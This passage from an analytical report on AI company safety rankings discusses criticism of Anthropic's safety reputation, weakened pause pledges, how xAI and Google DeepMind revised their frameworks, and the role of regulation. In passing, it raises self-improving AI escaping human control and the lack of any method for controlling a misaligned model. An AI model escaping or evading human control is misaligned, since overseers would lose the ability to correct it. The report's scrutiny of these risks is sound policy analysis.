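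The industry's youth is a good explanation for the 49 points that no company has earned, but a much weaker one for why a company lacks points within the peer ceiling of 51, because others in the same young industry have already made those commitments. Anthropic has earned two-thirds of those 51 points (34), and the median company about a third (18).

### Does first place give Anthropic cover?

Some critics worry that ranking first in a weak field makes a company look safe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks the company has always focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as the use of Claude in fraud.

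The most prominent criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and public support. They also said Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

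The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, two Nobel laureates and three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they rarely agree about AI. Some want to halt its development, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed it up. A few have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

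Several people connected with the Index also signed, including FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, and David Krueger, who has graded companies for all four editions. If Krueger serves on the next panel, he will be grading a company he has publicly condemned.

The three accusations are not equally strong:

- **The race to build self-improving AI.** Reviewers for the July Index made the same complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company.
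- **Weaker pledges.** Anthropic did drop its pause commitment in February, but "quietly" is wrong for that change. Stelling and colleagues point out that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for it. The word is fairer for the promise on insider threats that Anthropic removed in May 2025, days before releasing new models.
- **Self-serving regulation.** This one is harder to judge. A draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked in October. Mowshowitz thought it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how many state rules it would have overridden. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and did not include everything it wanted, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable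 and Troubling* (2026). In 2025 the Index's reviewers had praised Anthropic for opposing a federal ban on state AI rules.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly. Ten days later, in Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in protest, Anthropic said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

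The scorecards broadly support that claim about safeguards. But the claim compares Anthropic with its competitors, while the critics are asking whether any of these companies is safe enough. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. A high rank makes that belief easier to hold, even when the scores are low.

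Nate Soares, who signed the statement and leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses the same belief in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether the prospect of others building a technology less safely can justify building it when it threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

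Safety grades also leave out how dangerous a company's models could be if its precautions failed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That view is compatible with Anthropic's first place, because a C+ company with a highly capable model could pose a greater risk than an F company whose models can do much less. According to FLI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, including nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance.

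### Does the leader pull others up?

If Anthropic has started a race to the top, its competitors should be improving. The best evidence of improvement is that 11 companies have published safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first. Anthropic cannot take all the credit, since governments at the Seoul summit secured promises to publish frameworks. But its policy showed other companies that such a document was practical.

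Recent grades give less support to the idea. FLI graded eight companies in both December 2025 and July 2026, using nearly the same indicators. Only Meta's overall grade rose. Three companies' grades stayed the same and four fell, although OpenAI's score dropped by just 0.03.

Even Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is poor evidence of how much it improved, because it would have come fourth with its old score. Its D in December means it scored at least 1.0, and the highest score below it in July was 0.88. Meta's own score in July was 1.32. It did make some real improvements, including explaining in more detail how it identifies risks and rewarding people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But FLI also criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which undermines its policy on whistleblowers.

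xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and its score dropped by at least 0.35. FLI found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

Stelling and colleagues tracked how xAI and Google DeepMind changed the wording of their frameworks while the study was under way:

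| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside tests of safeguards | Commits to them | No commitment |
| xAI, contacting law enforcement | Will notify immediately | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind, speeding up AI research | Gives an example: twice the rate of 2020–2024 | Faster than "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
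| Google DeepMind, comparison with competitors | No provision | Can help justify a release |

Google DeepMind may have had good reasons for some of these changes, and it has since extended its framework to cover more risks, including manipulation and the internal use of new models. But the revised wording makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether either company has kept its promises.

The clearest evidence against a race to the top is FLI's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. In *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, the Center for AI Safety described this kind of retreat as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which in turn encourages companies to loosen them further.

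Anthropic may have contributed to the cycle. Since October 2024, its policy has allowed it to relax safeguards in response to less careful competitors, and Google DeepMind later added a similar provision. Both companies face the same competition, so this doesn't prove that Google DeepMind copied Anthropic, but Anthropic's exceptions can set an example for the industry if its good practices can.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a coordinated pause, but FLI notes that none of the three companies has promised to pause first.

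### The case for a legal floor

Laws can require all developers to meet a minimum standard, so that a careful company does not lose business by meeting it. This is most practical for governance, where good models already exist and auditors can check whether a company follows them. If regulation brought a company at the median up to SaferAI's ceiling for governance, its overall score would rise by

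(75 − 20) / 4 ≈ 14 points,

which would take it from 18% to about 32%, close to Anthropic's current score.

California's SB 53 makes the promises in large developers' frameworks enforceable, including those about models they use internally, but it lets companies decide much of what to promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, so the law could reward vague ones. If a company promises only to keep risks "acceptable", it is hard to show that it broke the promise. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for a company like Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

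The EU's Code of Practice goes further because it specifies what a framework must cover, and Stelling and colleagues say some of its provisions resemble their own criteria. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits. Together, these rules could prevent some of the retreats described above, or at least make companies explain them, but they can't provide a method for controlling a misaligned model if none exists.

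The Index also suggests that regulation alone doesn't produce good grades, especially if companies treat the legal minimum as all they need to do. FLI calls the EU a leader in AI safety regulation, yet the French company Mistral came last. FLI attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek (two D-s and an F) largely to China's regulatory environment. It says these companies leave existential safety entirely to government guidance, which it described as "complete passivity".

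Governments can also intervene without a safety framework. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Such orders can stop a model quickly, but they don't set out in advance what precautions would be enough. A federal safety law could set that standard nationwide. It could also weaken existing requirements if, like Anthropic's leaked draft, it overrode state laws without requiring at least as much.
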